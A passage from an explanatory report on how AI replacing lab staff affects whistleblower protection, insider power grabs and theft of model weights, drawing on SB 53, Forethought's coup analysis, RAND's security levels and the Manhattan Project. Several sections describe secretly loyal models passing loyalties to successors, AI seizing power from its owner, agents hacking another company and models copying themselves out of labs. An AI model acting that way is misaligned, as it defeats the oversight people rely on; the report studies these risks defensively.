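Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. According to the law's text on FindLaw, the company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. These rules are good for a large company, but LawAI thinks companies can probably work out who used the channel, especially if few employees have access to it, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. If every officer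 and director is accused, it is unclear who would act on the report.

SB 53 does not protect contractors, board members or people whose employment contracts fall under another state's or country's law. It protects reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority and certain people inside the company, but not reports to the press. An employee who faces retaliation can sue, and the state can fine the company up to $10,000, though that would hardly deter a company with billions in revenue. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, requires the Attorney General's first annual summary of covered employees' reports by 1 January 2027. There are no public figures yet on how often people use the law.

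New York's general whistleblower law protects contractors as well as employees, and it covers reports of serious dangers to public health or safety even when nobody has broken a law. Most other states protect only reports of illegal acts. New AI laws in those states help whistleblowers indirectly, because each new duty for companies gives employees another breach to report. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will similarly help staff who learn that a frontier lab has broken the Act's safety rules.

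### The European channel

The European Commission opened an online channel for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act on 24 November 2025. People connected to an AI company through their work can anonymously submit reports in any official EU language and exchange messages with officials. Reporting a breach of the Act did not by itself bring protection against retaliation until 2 August 2026, when the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive started to cover the Act.

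The directive is better suited than SB 53 to a lab where only a few senior people know a secret. It protects contractors, former staff, shareholders and board members, as well as colleagues who help a whistleblower. It also protects people who go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the public faces imminent danger.

However, the directive generally requires a private company to have an internal reporting channel only if it has at least 50 workers. The example lab would just meet this threshold, and could escape the requirement by dismissing one more person. SB 53 bases its requirement on revenue instead, so a lab can't avoid it by cutting staff.

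Protection outside the EU is doubtful. A researcher in San Francisco could send evidence to Brussels, but European law would probably not stop an American employer from firing the researcher. Google DeepMind's London staff would have to rely on British law, which protects workers who disclose dangers to health or safety.

### The federal bill

The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley's bill to create one, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), went to a Senate committee in May 2025. Sayidali and colleagues report that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress was still considering additions to the defence bill on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*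 (2026).

Grassley's bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security. It has no threshold of 50 casualties. Companies could not use contracts to remove the protection, which would make exit agreements like OpenAI's much less effective at stopping people from going to the authorities.

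Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find several gaps. The bill would leave out researchers at independent organisations that test a lab's models without being its contractors, though they may be among the few outsiders who know about a problem. It doesn't explicitly cover unvested shares or immigration status, so a senior employee could still lose valuable shares and a foreign employee could lose the right to stay in the country. It would also protect a report of danger only if the company had failed to respond appropriately. A company could claim that almost any response was appropriate, and a lone whistleblower would have to prove otherwise.

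Staff abroad might not be protected. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that an American financial whistleblower law did not protect a man who had worked for a US company's subsidiaries in Latin America, because Congress had not clearly extended the law to work done overseas.

Congress could also weaken the state laws. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a draft House bill, has its own section against retaliation but would override state AI laws for three years, according to *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would also override them. The final wording would determine whether staff gained or lost protection.

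| Law | When few people know | Senior people | Contractors | People outside the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Anonymous channel, but the company may guess who used it | Employees with safety duties, not board members | No | No, unless California law governs their contract |
| New York's general law | Protects reports of danger, but can't hide the source | Yes, if employees | Yes | Doubtful |
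| EU directive | Officials must keep names confidential | Yes, including board members and shareholders | Yes | Can report, but protection is doubtful |
| Federal bill, not yet law | Compensation after retaliation | Yes, but unvested shares are uncertain | Yes, but not all outside testers | Doubtful |

### Proving retaliation

Being one of few suspects could help a whistleblower in court, because retaliation cases often depend on whether the employer knew who made the report. A chief executive can plausibly deny knowing which of 100 people made it, but the denial is less plausible when only four people could have. Under SB 53, an employee has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

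Companies can often give another reason for dismissing an employee who raised concerns. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch. It said the dismissal was unrelated to the objections and accused the executive of discriminating against a colleague, which the executive denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out how hard it is to prove retaliation in such a case. At a lab whose agents have taken over most of the work, managers could explain a dismissal even more easily by saying they no longer needed the person.

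## How a small staff makes an insider power grab easier

An insider power grab is an attempt by people who run, work in or command an AI project to gain power they have no legitimate claim to. For example, a chief executive might try to escape the control of the company's board or, in the extreme case, overthrow a government. Taking over a country has usually required thousands of people to help or stand aside, far more than the few who must keep quiet for a chief executive to bury a bad test result.

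There is no public evidence that any AI lab's leader has tried to overthrow a government. The argument that one could do so rests on the history of coups, political theory about how many supporters a leader needs, and forecasts of AI that could replace those supporters, though the forecasts are the weakest part.

### Why a coup in Berlin failed

On 13 March 1920 a naval brigade of about 5,000 men marched into Berlin, and Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, declared himself chancellor of Germany. Most army commanders would not fire on fellow soldiers, so the elected government fled. But many senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. About 12 million people joined a general strike, and Berlin lost its trams, its newspapers and much of its power supply. Kapp gave up on 17 March.

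Historians disagree about how much the strike mattered compared with the officials' refusal to cooperate. Kapp had also planned badly, and many officers were waiting to see who would win. But no army drove the brigade out of Berlin. The coup failed largely because people whose work Kapp needed refused to do it. A lab's staff can restrain its leaders in a similar way.

A coup can succeed without most of the army, according to a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, explains the theory in AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Soldiers dread fighting one another, so they back whichever side they expect the others to back. A tenth of an army can win if the rest think it has already won, even if most of them preferred the old government.

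Running a country after a coup takes many more people than the coup itself. Davidson cites Ghana, where a military government handed back power after discontent spread through society. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI would change this, because the new rulers could use it to replace people who refused to cooperate.

### How many supporters a leader needs

Political scientists measure this kind of dependence by the size of a leader's winning coalition, the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The coalition is drawn from the people with a say in choosing the leader. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) calls these people the selectorate. In a democracy the selectorate is the electorate, while in a dictatorship it may be a few hundred officers or party officials.

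Suppose a leader has $1,000, and spending it all on something that benefits everyone would be worth $20 to each person. A leader who needs ten supporters can instead pay them $100 each, which they will prefer, but one who needs 100 can pay only $10 each, so they would rather have the public benefit. With these figures, bribery stops being the better offer once the leader needs 50 supporters.

Suppose a leader at the example lab has a plan that needs help from a tenth of the staff. Before the cuts, the leader has to persuade 100 people, and probably needs a plan that many of them think is good. After the cuts, the leader needs only five people and can afford to buy their help.

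The theory also predicts how loyal a leader's supporters will be. Someone who deserts the leader for a challenger may not get a place in the new coalition. In the model, the chance of getting one is the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. That is 10% whether the leader needs 100 people out of 1,000 or five out of 50, so the cuts leave the leader with fewer supporters to reward but don't make them more loyal. If agents instead reduced the number needed to five while the lab kept all 1,000 staff, the chance would fall to 0.5%. The five would then have a strong reason to stay loyal, because so many others could replace them.

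The theory doesn't fit a company well, because staff don't formally choose the chief executive. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critique of the theory, questions how useful its two concepts are even in dictatorships, where formal rules for changing leaders may be absent or meaningless. Formal rules can also be a poor guide to whose support matters in a lab. In November 2023, OpenAI's board had enough votes to dismiss Sam Altman, but discovered only afterwards that it also needed the staff's support. The theory is still useful for its central point that leaders treat people better when they need more of them.

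### Three ways AI could raise the risk

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in detail how AI could remove a leader's need for supporters. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. They estimate that AI companies could run millions or even billions of copies of such systems by 2030, and identify three risk factors.

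One risk is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to an institution's leaders. In one example, a lab builds an AI system to replace senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers successfully argue that this would reduce productivity. The lab can make this choice without anyone planning a coup, and the system will then obey some orders that the engineers might have refused.

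The second risk factor is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group against its stated instructions. Forethought considers an executive at a leading lab the person most likely to arrange this. In 2025, building a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would have been very hard because it took so much technical work. If AI agents could do that work, an executive might not need any human help. A secretly loyal model could also pass its loyalty on to the models it helped to build, including ones the lab later sold to governments. Researchers have already trained models to hide their goals, but so far the deception is basic and easy to discover.

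The third is exclusive access to the most capable AI. The number of frontier labs could shrink as costs rise, or one lab could pull far ahead once its AI began to improve itself. Access could also narrow within a lab. Many researchers now need the strongest models for their work, but a lab that had replaced its researchers could limit access to a few executives. They might even be able to hide how capable the models were.

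These risk factors reinforce one another. Openly obedient agents could build secretly loyal successors, and outsiders without comparable AI would have more trouble detecting those loyalties.

### A fictional lab leader

Forethought illustrates this with an invented character, Nathan Reeves, whom the US government puts in charge of a single national AI project in 2030. Once the project's AI can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he has the systems make all their successors secretly loyal to him. Security tests don't detect this, because no outside organisation has AI as capable as the project's. The armed forces adopt the new systems, and Reeves uses them to take over the government when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict.

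The loss of staff matters most in the middle of this story. Reeves used to work through dozens of human teams, and some of their members would probably have noticed what he was doing, objected or told someone. After replacing them, he can change every later model without explaining the change to anyone. He could also see his initial motive as protective, so screening leaders for obvious ambition might not have excluded him.

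The story also needs four other things to go wrong: the project has no close rival, tests miss the secret loyalty, the AI systems never refuse, and the armed forces rely heavily on those systems. So even if the story shows that a power grab is possible, it doesn't show that one is likely. If each of the four had an independent 50% chance of happening, all of them would happen about 6% of the time. That figure is only an illustration, and a power grab could happen in other ways.

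### Three routes to a coup

In an interview by Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups...*, Davidson distinguishes three threats.

1. Someone turns an existing military against the government. Forethought describes three versions, in which military AI systems obey one person by design, have a secret loyalty, or fall to hackers.
2. A private group builds its own armed force. Doing this in secret has been practically impossible because it takes so many workers, but AI and robots might one day replace them.
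3. An elected leader uses AI to dismantle the checks on their power, for example by replacing civil servants who would object.

A shrinking lab staff matters most for power grabs that rely on secret loyalties in AI models or on a privately built armed force, because both could begin inside an AI company. An elected leader, by contrast, could dismantle checks on their power using models from a fully staffed lab. In that case, the people whose absence made the power grab easier would be government employees.

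The third route, in which elected leaders gradually remove checks on their power, also has the most precedent in democracies. Davidson cites Venezuela and Hungary as examples. More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but almost none were in mature democracies, and no army of machines has ever taken over a country.

### What depends on the number of staff

A small staff makes an insider power grab easier because it leaves fewer people who could stop a leader from misusing the AI. It isn't sufficient, since a lab of 50 people whose agents could write only routine code would have little power to abuse. Nor is it necessary. A lab of 5,000 could be dangerous if its chief executive alone controlled a model far more capable than anyone else's.

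| Step in the argument | Do fewer staff contribute? | Does it need more capable AI? | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader has fewer people to persuade | Yes | No | Arithmetic and the history of coups |
| Nobody at the lab notices a tampered model | Yes | Yes, if agents do all the work | Indirect evidence from other kinds of faults |
| Agents obey orders that staff would refuse | Only by making agents' obedience matter more | Partly, but training matters more | Depends on the model |
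| Outside testers miss a secret loyalty | A little, since fewer insiders can warn them | Yes | Conjecture beyond simple experiments |
| One lab gets far ahead of its rivals | No | Yes | Conjecture |
| Machines replace soldiers and officials | No | Yes, and governments must adopt them | Conjecture |

The steps at the top of the table, which depend on staff numbers, have better support than those at the bottom, which depend on forecasts about future AI, so confidence in the first group should not extend to the second. But a lab could lose the protection of a large staff before anyone knew whether the forecasts were right, and it might have trouble rebuilding that staff afterwards.

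For now, leaders depend on their researchers because AI agents need human help with many research tasks. An executive who wanted to change a frontier model in secret would probably still need skilled accomplices.

A small staff also has an advantage, because fewer people can tamper with a model. Suppose each employee had a one-in-100,000 chance of trying in a given year. Cutting the staff from 1,000 to 50 would lower the yearly chance of an attempt from about 1% to 0.05%. This would reduce the risk from rogue engineers but not from the chief executive, who would remain in place with fewer colleagues watching.

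Forethought recommends that different human teams control different stages of AI development, even after AI could do all the work. It also recommends that employees keep access to the lab's best AI research tools and some influence over its decisions. A determined leader could remove some of these protections, but Forethought argues that they would still help because many people would try to seize power only if they came across an easy opportunity.

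### What the models of 2026 change

Exclusive access became less hypothetical in 2026, when Anthropic decided its model Claude Mythos, which could find and exploit software flaws on its own, was too dangerous for public release. Anthropic limited it to its own staff, a few customers and the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme to protect important computer systems. The partners included Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase.

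A model with these skills reduces the number of experts needed for a serious cyberattack, and so the number of people who could refuse to take part. This supports the claim that AI can let a smaller group carry out a harmful act. But governing a country takes much more than disrupting its computers. Kapp held the capital for four days and still couldn't get money from the central bank.

Project Glasswing resembles one of Forethought's recommendations, to give powerful hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems. It gave defenders time to repair flaws before other labs built similar models, but it also left one company to decide which organisations to protect first. Anthropic had good reasons to restrict the model, so outsiders can't treat restricted access as a sign of bad intentions. To judge intentions, they would need to know who inside the company can use the model,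 and for what.

### Power in few hands without a coup

A small group could also end up making important decisions without breaking any law. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while people and institutions would still need about as long as before to think and negotiate. If events had moved ten times faster, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. A leader with so little time would probably consult fewer people and rely more on AI advice.

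MacAskill and Moorhouse think the best AI advice could be available to most of the public or only to "a very narrow slice of society", such as the heads of the AI companies. They also suggest that AI researchers form a bloc that refuses to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. The researchers would have to do this soon, because they will lose most of their influence once AI can do their research.

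Only a handful of people inside AI companies already effectively set the dispositions of models that millions of people use, according to a summary of a later interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*. This is true even at companies with thousands of employees, so hiring more people would not by itself give more of them a say.

Hadshar thinks discussions of coups can distract from slower changes. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, she describes two other ways a few people could gain control. They could become rich enough to influence or bypass governments, or the public could lose the ability to understand what was happening and organise against it. AI contributes to both by making human work less valuable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, but with enough AI workers, a small group might manage a comparable project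 without convincing anyone it was a good idea.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines an America that still holds elections, but where technology companies' AI systems influence which candidates run and what voters hear. In this scenario, most people live on government payments and have no work to withhold, so a strike like the one against Kapp would achieve nothing.

Hadshar's best historical evidence comes from countries that rely on oil revenue. Their governments depend less on taxing citizens and are often undemocratic. Norway is an exception, perhaps because it was a strong democracy before it found oil. Hadshar suggests another explanation, that Norway relies less on oil. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30% of its government revenue, compared with 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. The comparison makes her worry reasonable, but it can't show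 how a democracy would change if nearly all of its revenue came from AI.

Hadshar and Davidson disagree about how much weight to give sudden power grabs. The announcement *New 80k problem profile* notes that a single person would find it difficult to end up in charge without a sudden power grab. It leaves open whether it is best to intervene during the power grab or earlier, while checks are eroding.

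### Would armies, courts and rival labs stop it?

The obvious objection is that a lab's leader would have to overcome the rest of the country as well as the lab's staff. Soldiers in established democracies are loyal to the constitution and expect their fellow soldiers to be loyal to it too. Judges can rule against a company, police can arrest its chief executive, and rival labs can inspect its models or help the government resist.

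Forethought replies that these checks could weaken together. If one lab had by far the best AI, governments might buy most of their systems from it and lack equally capable tools to test them. A secret loyalty in those systems would then disable several checks at once. Courts also need people to enforce their rulings, and plotters would not have to defeat a whole army if most of it stood aside.

This reply depends heavily on one lab having a large lead. It also requires armed forces to trust AI with important duties, though they usually adopt new technology slowly. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that slow adoption makes her more worried, because armed forces with little practice at vetting AI might rush to deploy it in a crisis, as the United States rushed to build an atomic bomb. That is a reasonable concern about the future, but for now slow adoption supports the objection. As long as several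 labs stay close in capability and people run the armed forces, a lab's leader has little chance of taking over a country.

Each extra accomplice a plot needs is another possible defector. This is the reply to a second objection, that small plots are fragile because a single defector can expose them, and someone in a group of five knows more and has better proof than someone in a group of 100. Suppose each person a plot needs has a 90% chance of going along, independently of the others. Everyone would go along 59% of the time in a group of five, 12% of the time in a group of 20, and only about once in 38,000 attempts in a group of 100.

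Leaders planning a power grab can lower the risk of exposure by choosing accomplices carefully, for example by selecting staff for obedience. If AI agents can do all the work, a leader needs no accomplices, and only an outsider or one of the agents could expose the plot. Preventing it then depends largely on whether labs train their models to refuse to help.

### Could leaders lose control of their own AI?

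A leader who replaced all their staff with AI might end up under the AI's control. OpenAI's agents hacked another company in July 2026, so leaders have good reason to doubt that agents will always act as intended. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that this fear could discourage people from using AI to seize power.

The risk that an AI system has goals of its own would discourage only leaders who recognised it. Such a system might behave well until its owner depended on it. Forethought points out that a coup could succeed for a while, and the AI could then take power from the person who had ordered it. The risk therefore makes a leader less likely to keep power, but does much less to protect everyone else.

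MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to attempt a power grab before AI attempts one alone, because AI could take over more easily with help from people who already had power. That seems plausible, though there is no historical record to check it against.

### Fear of a coup as a pretext

A government could install its own allies at an AI lab, or take the lab over, while claiming, perhaps sincerely, to be preventing a coup. This would reduce the chief executive's power but could increase that of a president or minister. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this risk and adds that public warnings about power grabs could give ambitious people ideas, or lead rivals to seize power first because they expect someone else to.

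The objection is a good reason to judge each proposal by who would gain control. Forethought advises governments not to merge frontier labs into one project unless necessary to reduce other risks, because a project with no rivals would be harder to check. Dividing oversight among the legislature, the courts and independent testers would give each some power to object without letting any of them run the lab. This oversight would still increase the government's influence, and a party that controlled all these bodies could abuse that influence.

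Agreeing on such limits should be easier before anyone knows who will be ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the United States and China should each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources that advanced AI brings to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one of them has won, it no longer has a reason to share. Rival lab leaders and political parties also have more reason to accept limits while each still fears that another will win.

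## Small security-cleared teams, theft and internal checks

An employee who could expose a leader's power grab could also steal the lab's model. Security specialists therefore usually want few people to have access to a frontier model, especially its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training and needs only enough computing power to run the model. The company's rules and monitoring don't apply to the stolen copy.

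An insider threat is the danger that someone with legitimate access will steal, leak or sabotage something, either willingly or because an outsider has bribed, threatened or hacked them. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

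Suppose each person with access to the weights has a 0.2% chance per year of leaking them or letting an attacker in. By the same formula as for noticing faults, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 86% with 1,000 people and 10% with 50. If careful vetting halved each person's risk, the chance with 50 people would fall to 5%.

Spies might respond by putting more effort into each of the 50. But each person's risk would have to rise twentyfold, to about 4% a year, to cancel the benefit of having fewer people. If it only doubled, the overall yearly risk would be 18%, still far below 86%.

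The 0.2% figure is invented. People outside a company can also leak its models, and cutting staff would not have prevented either of the following leaks. Meta's LLaMA reached the public in 2023 after the company had shared it with outside researchers. When a model from the French company Mistral leaked in 2024, Mistral's chief executive blamed a customer's employee.

### RAND's five security levels

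RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | The routine operations of leading state hackers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

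RAND judged that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. A year later no company had reached even SL3, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which falls short of SL2.

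SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders, and it sets a separate limit on the number of people with each of three kinds of access to the weights. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights, with a cap on how much data they can take out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and only 20 may make copies. If each person with access poses a 0.2% risk of theft per year, letting only 20 people make copies lowers the yearly risk to 4%. A lab of 1,000 that follows this advice is therefore safer from theft than a lab of 50 where everyone has access.

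The cap on data makes theft slow. In one of RAND's examples, each researcher may take out one gigabyte a month. One person copying a one-terabyte model would need 83 years, but a group of 50 would need only 20 months. RAND advises labs to assume that a tenth of the data, or less, would make a useful copy. At a tenth, one person would need about eight years and a group of 50 only two months. A lab therefore needs to limit the number of accounts as well as the data that can be taken out through each one.

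Some of RAND's experts insisted that model weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

Good security also needs people. For SL3, RAND recommends a security team of two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger. The example lab would need 50 security staff before the cuts and 24 afterwards, nearly half of its remaining staff. For SL4, RAND recommends about 100, twice the lab's remaining staff. Agents may now be able to do some of this work, but 50 people could not meet RAND's advice by themselves. Colleagues also help to catch thieves. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases that ended in an employee's conviction, someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

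Labs have adopted parts of this advice. In May 2025 Anthropic began requiring two people to approve access to the weights of its most capable models, and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. It did not promise that these measures would stop sophisticated insiders. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted who could know about new projects, and that staff working on one model could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues who had permission to know about it.

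Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, drafted rules to let labs, particularly those close to automating all of their research, reach the top security level by 2028 or 2029. The rules put every employee in one of five tiers. Only people in the top tier may go unescorted into the rooms that house the protected network, and two of them must be present at all times. Staffing one such room around the clock would take 336 hours a week, the work of more than eight full-time people.

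Thiergart and colleagues also treat AI models as possible insiders, because a model could sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab. Their draft has no measures specific to this threat yet. If the example lab gave its agents the access that its 950 former employees had, the agents would replace those employees as possible insiders.

### Two-person approval

Under two-person approval, nobody can carry out a sensitive action, such as copying the weights, until a second authorised person agrees. A lab can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person's part works alone. A thief then needs an accomplice. With the same 0.2% risk per person, these are the yearly chances that a lab has enough corrupt or compromised people for a theft:

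| People who can approve a copy | If one is enough | If it takes two |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86% | 59% |
| 50 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 4% | 0.07% |

Two-person approval therefore works much better in a small group. The last column is somewhat pessimistic, because two corrupt employees might never find each other. However, a spy agency that controlled both could introduce them.

It is also too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes people act independently, but a thief can recruit others. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling cipher keys to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s and later brought in a friend, a brother and a son. The FBI caught him in 1985 after a tip from his former wife. If a corrupt employee at a lab of 50 had a one-in-twenty chance of recruiting a colleague, the yearly risk would roughly double, from 0.5% to 1%. The US standards agency NIST,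 whose guidance Thiergart and colleagues build on, suggests rotating approval duty so that the same two people do not always work together.

Pressure from above is harder to guard against. Suppose a chief executive orders an improper copy of the weights, and each approver would give in 90% of the time because their job depends on the chief executive. Requiring a second approver lowers the chance of success only from 90% to 81%. RAND's SL4 includes two measures that could help. Changes to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours, which gives several people time to see and block them. Staff should also know how to report suspicious access to someone outside the company, for instance to the FBI if a senior official is involved.

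Two-person approval can be dangerous when a delay would do harm. For example, a lab shouldn't need two people's approval to stop an agent that is attacking another company.

### Narrow access and wide visibility

Cutting a lab's staff from 1,000 to 50 reduces the threat of theft, but it also weakens protection against abuse by the lab's leaders. One insider is enough to commit theft or expose abuse, and a smaller staff is less likely to include someone who would do either.

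But stealing a model and exposing its misuse require different kinds of access. A thief needs the weights. Someone who wants to expose a leader needs to see what the lab is doing, including who approved a training run, what the safety tests found, who used the weights, and what instructions the lab gave its models. Suppose each person who can see these records has a 0.5% yearly chance of exposing an abuse:

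| Arrangement | Can copy weights | Can see records | Chance of theft | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 staff, everything open | 1,000 | 1,000 | 86% | 99% |
| 50 staff, everything open | 50 | 50 | 10% | 22% |
| 50 staff, everything restricted | 20 | 5 | 4% | 2% |
| 1,000 staff, only weights restricted | 20 | 1,000 | 4% | 99% |

The last arrangement is as good as any other on both measures. A lab can get most of the security benefit of a small team without dismissing anyone.

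Some conflict remains because weights aren't the only thing worth stealing. In a later report, RAND describes research ideas as far harder to contain than weights, since they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A competitor that learned a better training method could use it to build its own model. Detailed training logs might reveal such methods, but they might also help an employee spot tampering. A lab could show most staff the decisions, test results and model instructions, and let a smaller but varied group read the full logs. It would also have to keep some security measures secret, such as fake copies of the weights that set off an alarm when someone opens them.

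### What secrecy did at the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs, is the best-known attempt to build a dangerous technology in secret. Its director, General Leslie Groves, relied on compartmentalisation, giving workers only the information their jobs required. Most of them did not know they were helping to build a bomb.

This nearly caused a serious accident at a uranium enrichment plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The physicist Richard Feynman later described how a colleague, Emilio Segrè, visited the plant and saw workers handling uranium in solution without knowing the danger. Army officials there knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but not that a chain reaction could start with much less of it in water. Segrè's visit led Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, to send Feynman to explain the physics, and the plant's engineers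 changed their designs.

Feynman also thought secrecy slowed the work. A group of technicians at Los Alamos solved three problems in nine months without knowing what their calculations were for. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months. Feynman had also taken charge of the group by then, so knowing the purpose can't account for all the improvement, but he recalled that the technicians began inventing better methods themselves.

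Compartmentalisation did not keep the secret either. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, separately gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design. British security officials had cleared Fuchs. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director of Los Alamos, had persuaded Groves to allow freer discussion there, which may have made spying easier. But Fuchs would have known much of the bomb's design even under the strictest rules, because he worked on it.

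Secrecy did make objections less effective. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up, and asked to leave. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Security officers, who had a file wrongly suggesting he was a spy, let him go on condition that he did not tell his colleagues why. His colleagues heard instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his moral objection could not persuade any of them to follow.

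In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman to limit the use of the atomic bomb against Japan. They sent it through official channels, and Truman never saw it. He had learned what the Manhattan Project was building only after becoming president that April. Project staff could recognise a moral problem, but secrecy cut them off from one another and from elected leaders.

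### Proposals for a security-cleared AI project

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI companies were too easy to spy on to be trusted with superhuman AI. He predicted that the US government would run its own project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred researchers working in a secure facility. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. As of December 2026, private companies still run the American frontier labs.

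More recent proposals mostly leave companies in charge. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests a partnership between companies and allied governments, led by the United States, and predicts that companies will need help from intelligence agencies to protect models from other states. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to imitate government clearances. Under their draft, every employee would complete a long background questionnaire based on the government's and undergo new checks every 13 to 18 months. People in the top two tiers would also have interviews. But companies can legally consult fewer records than a government, so Thiergart and colleagues think labs may eventually need the state's help with vetting.

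That would give officials a say in who works at a lab, which they could use against critics. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission took away Oppenheimer's clearance after a hearing that partly concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The government annulled the decision in 2022. A clearance system would probably also exclude many foreign researchers, leaving fewer people able to do the work and to question it.

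*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, depicts a secretive lab with help from the government. Only the team building the company's new model, its leaders and security staff, and a few dozen officials know what the model can do. Chinese spies are already inside this group, and China still steals the model's weights. Later the company finds signs that a newer model is working against it, and the public learns of this only because somebody leaks a memo. Because the scenario is fictional, it is not evidence that secrecy would fail this way, but it does show how a lab could keep the public uninformed without keeping spies out.

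Kokotajlo argues more directly in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that if only a small group knows about the most capable models, few experts can look for flaws in them, and the public can't object to how the company plans to use them. He fears this more than a lab losing some of its lead over its rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, objects instead that a government project of this size would be impossible to hide, and that rival states that feared its success might sabotage it.

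The critics' strongest point is that some harms of secrecy are certain, such as losing outside experts' help, while its protection against a determined state is doubtful. But their position carries a real risk, because a hostile government or criminal group that stole a model capable of designing weapons could use it without any of the checks that openness provides. That is a good reason to guard the weights very closely, which a lab can do without hiding the model's existence, its test results or its instructions.

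### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

Labs need rules about confidential information to prevent theft, but leaders can also use these rules against staff who raise concerns. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and the three accused the company of using its rules in this way.

OpenAI announced the dismissals on 1 October and said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' information* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

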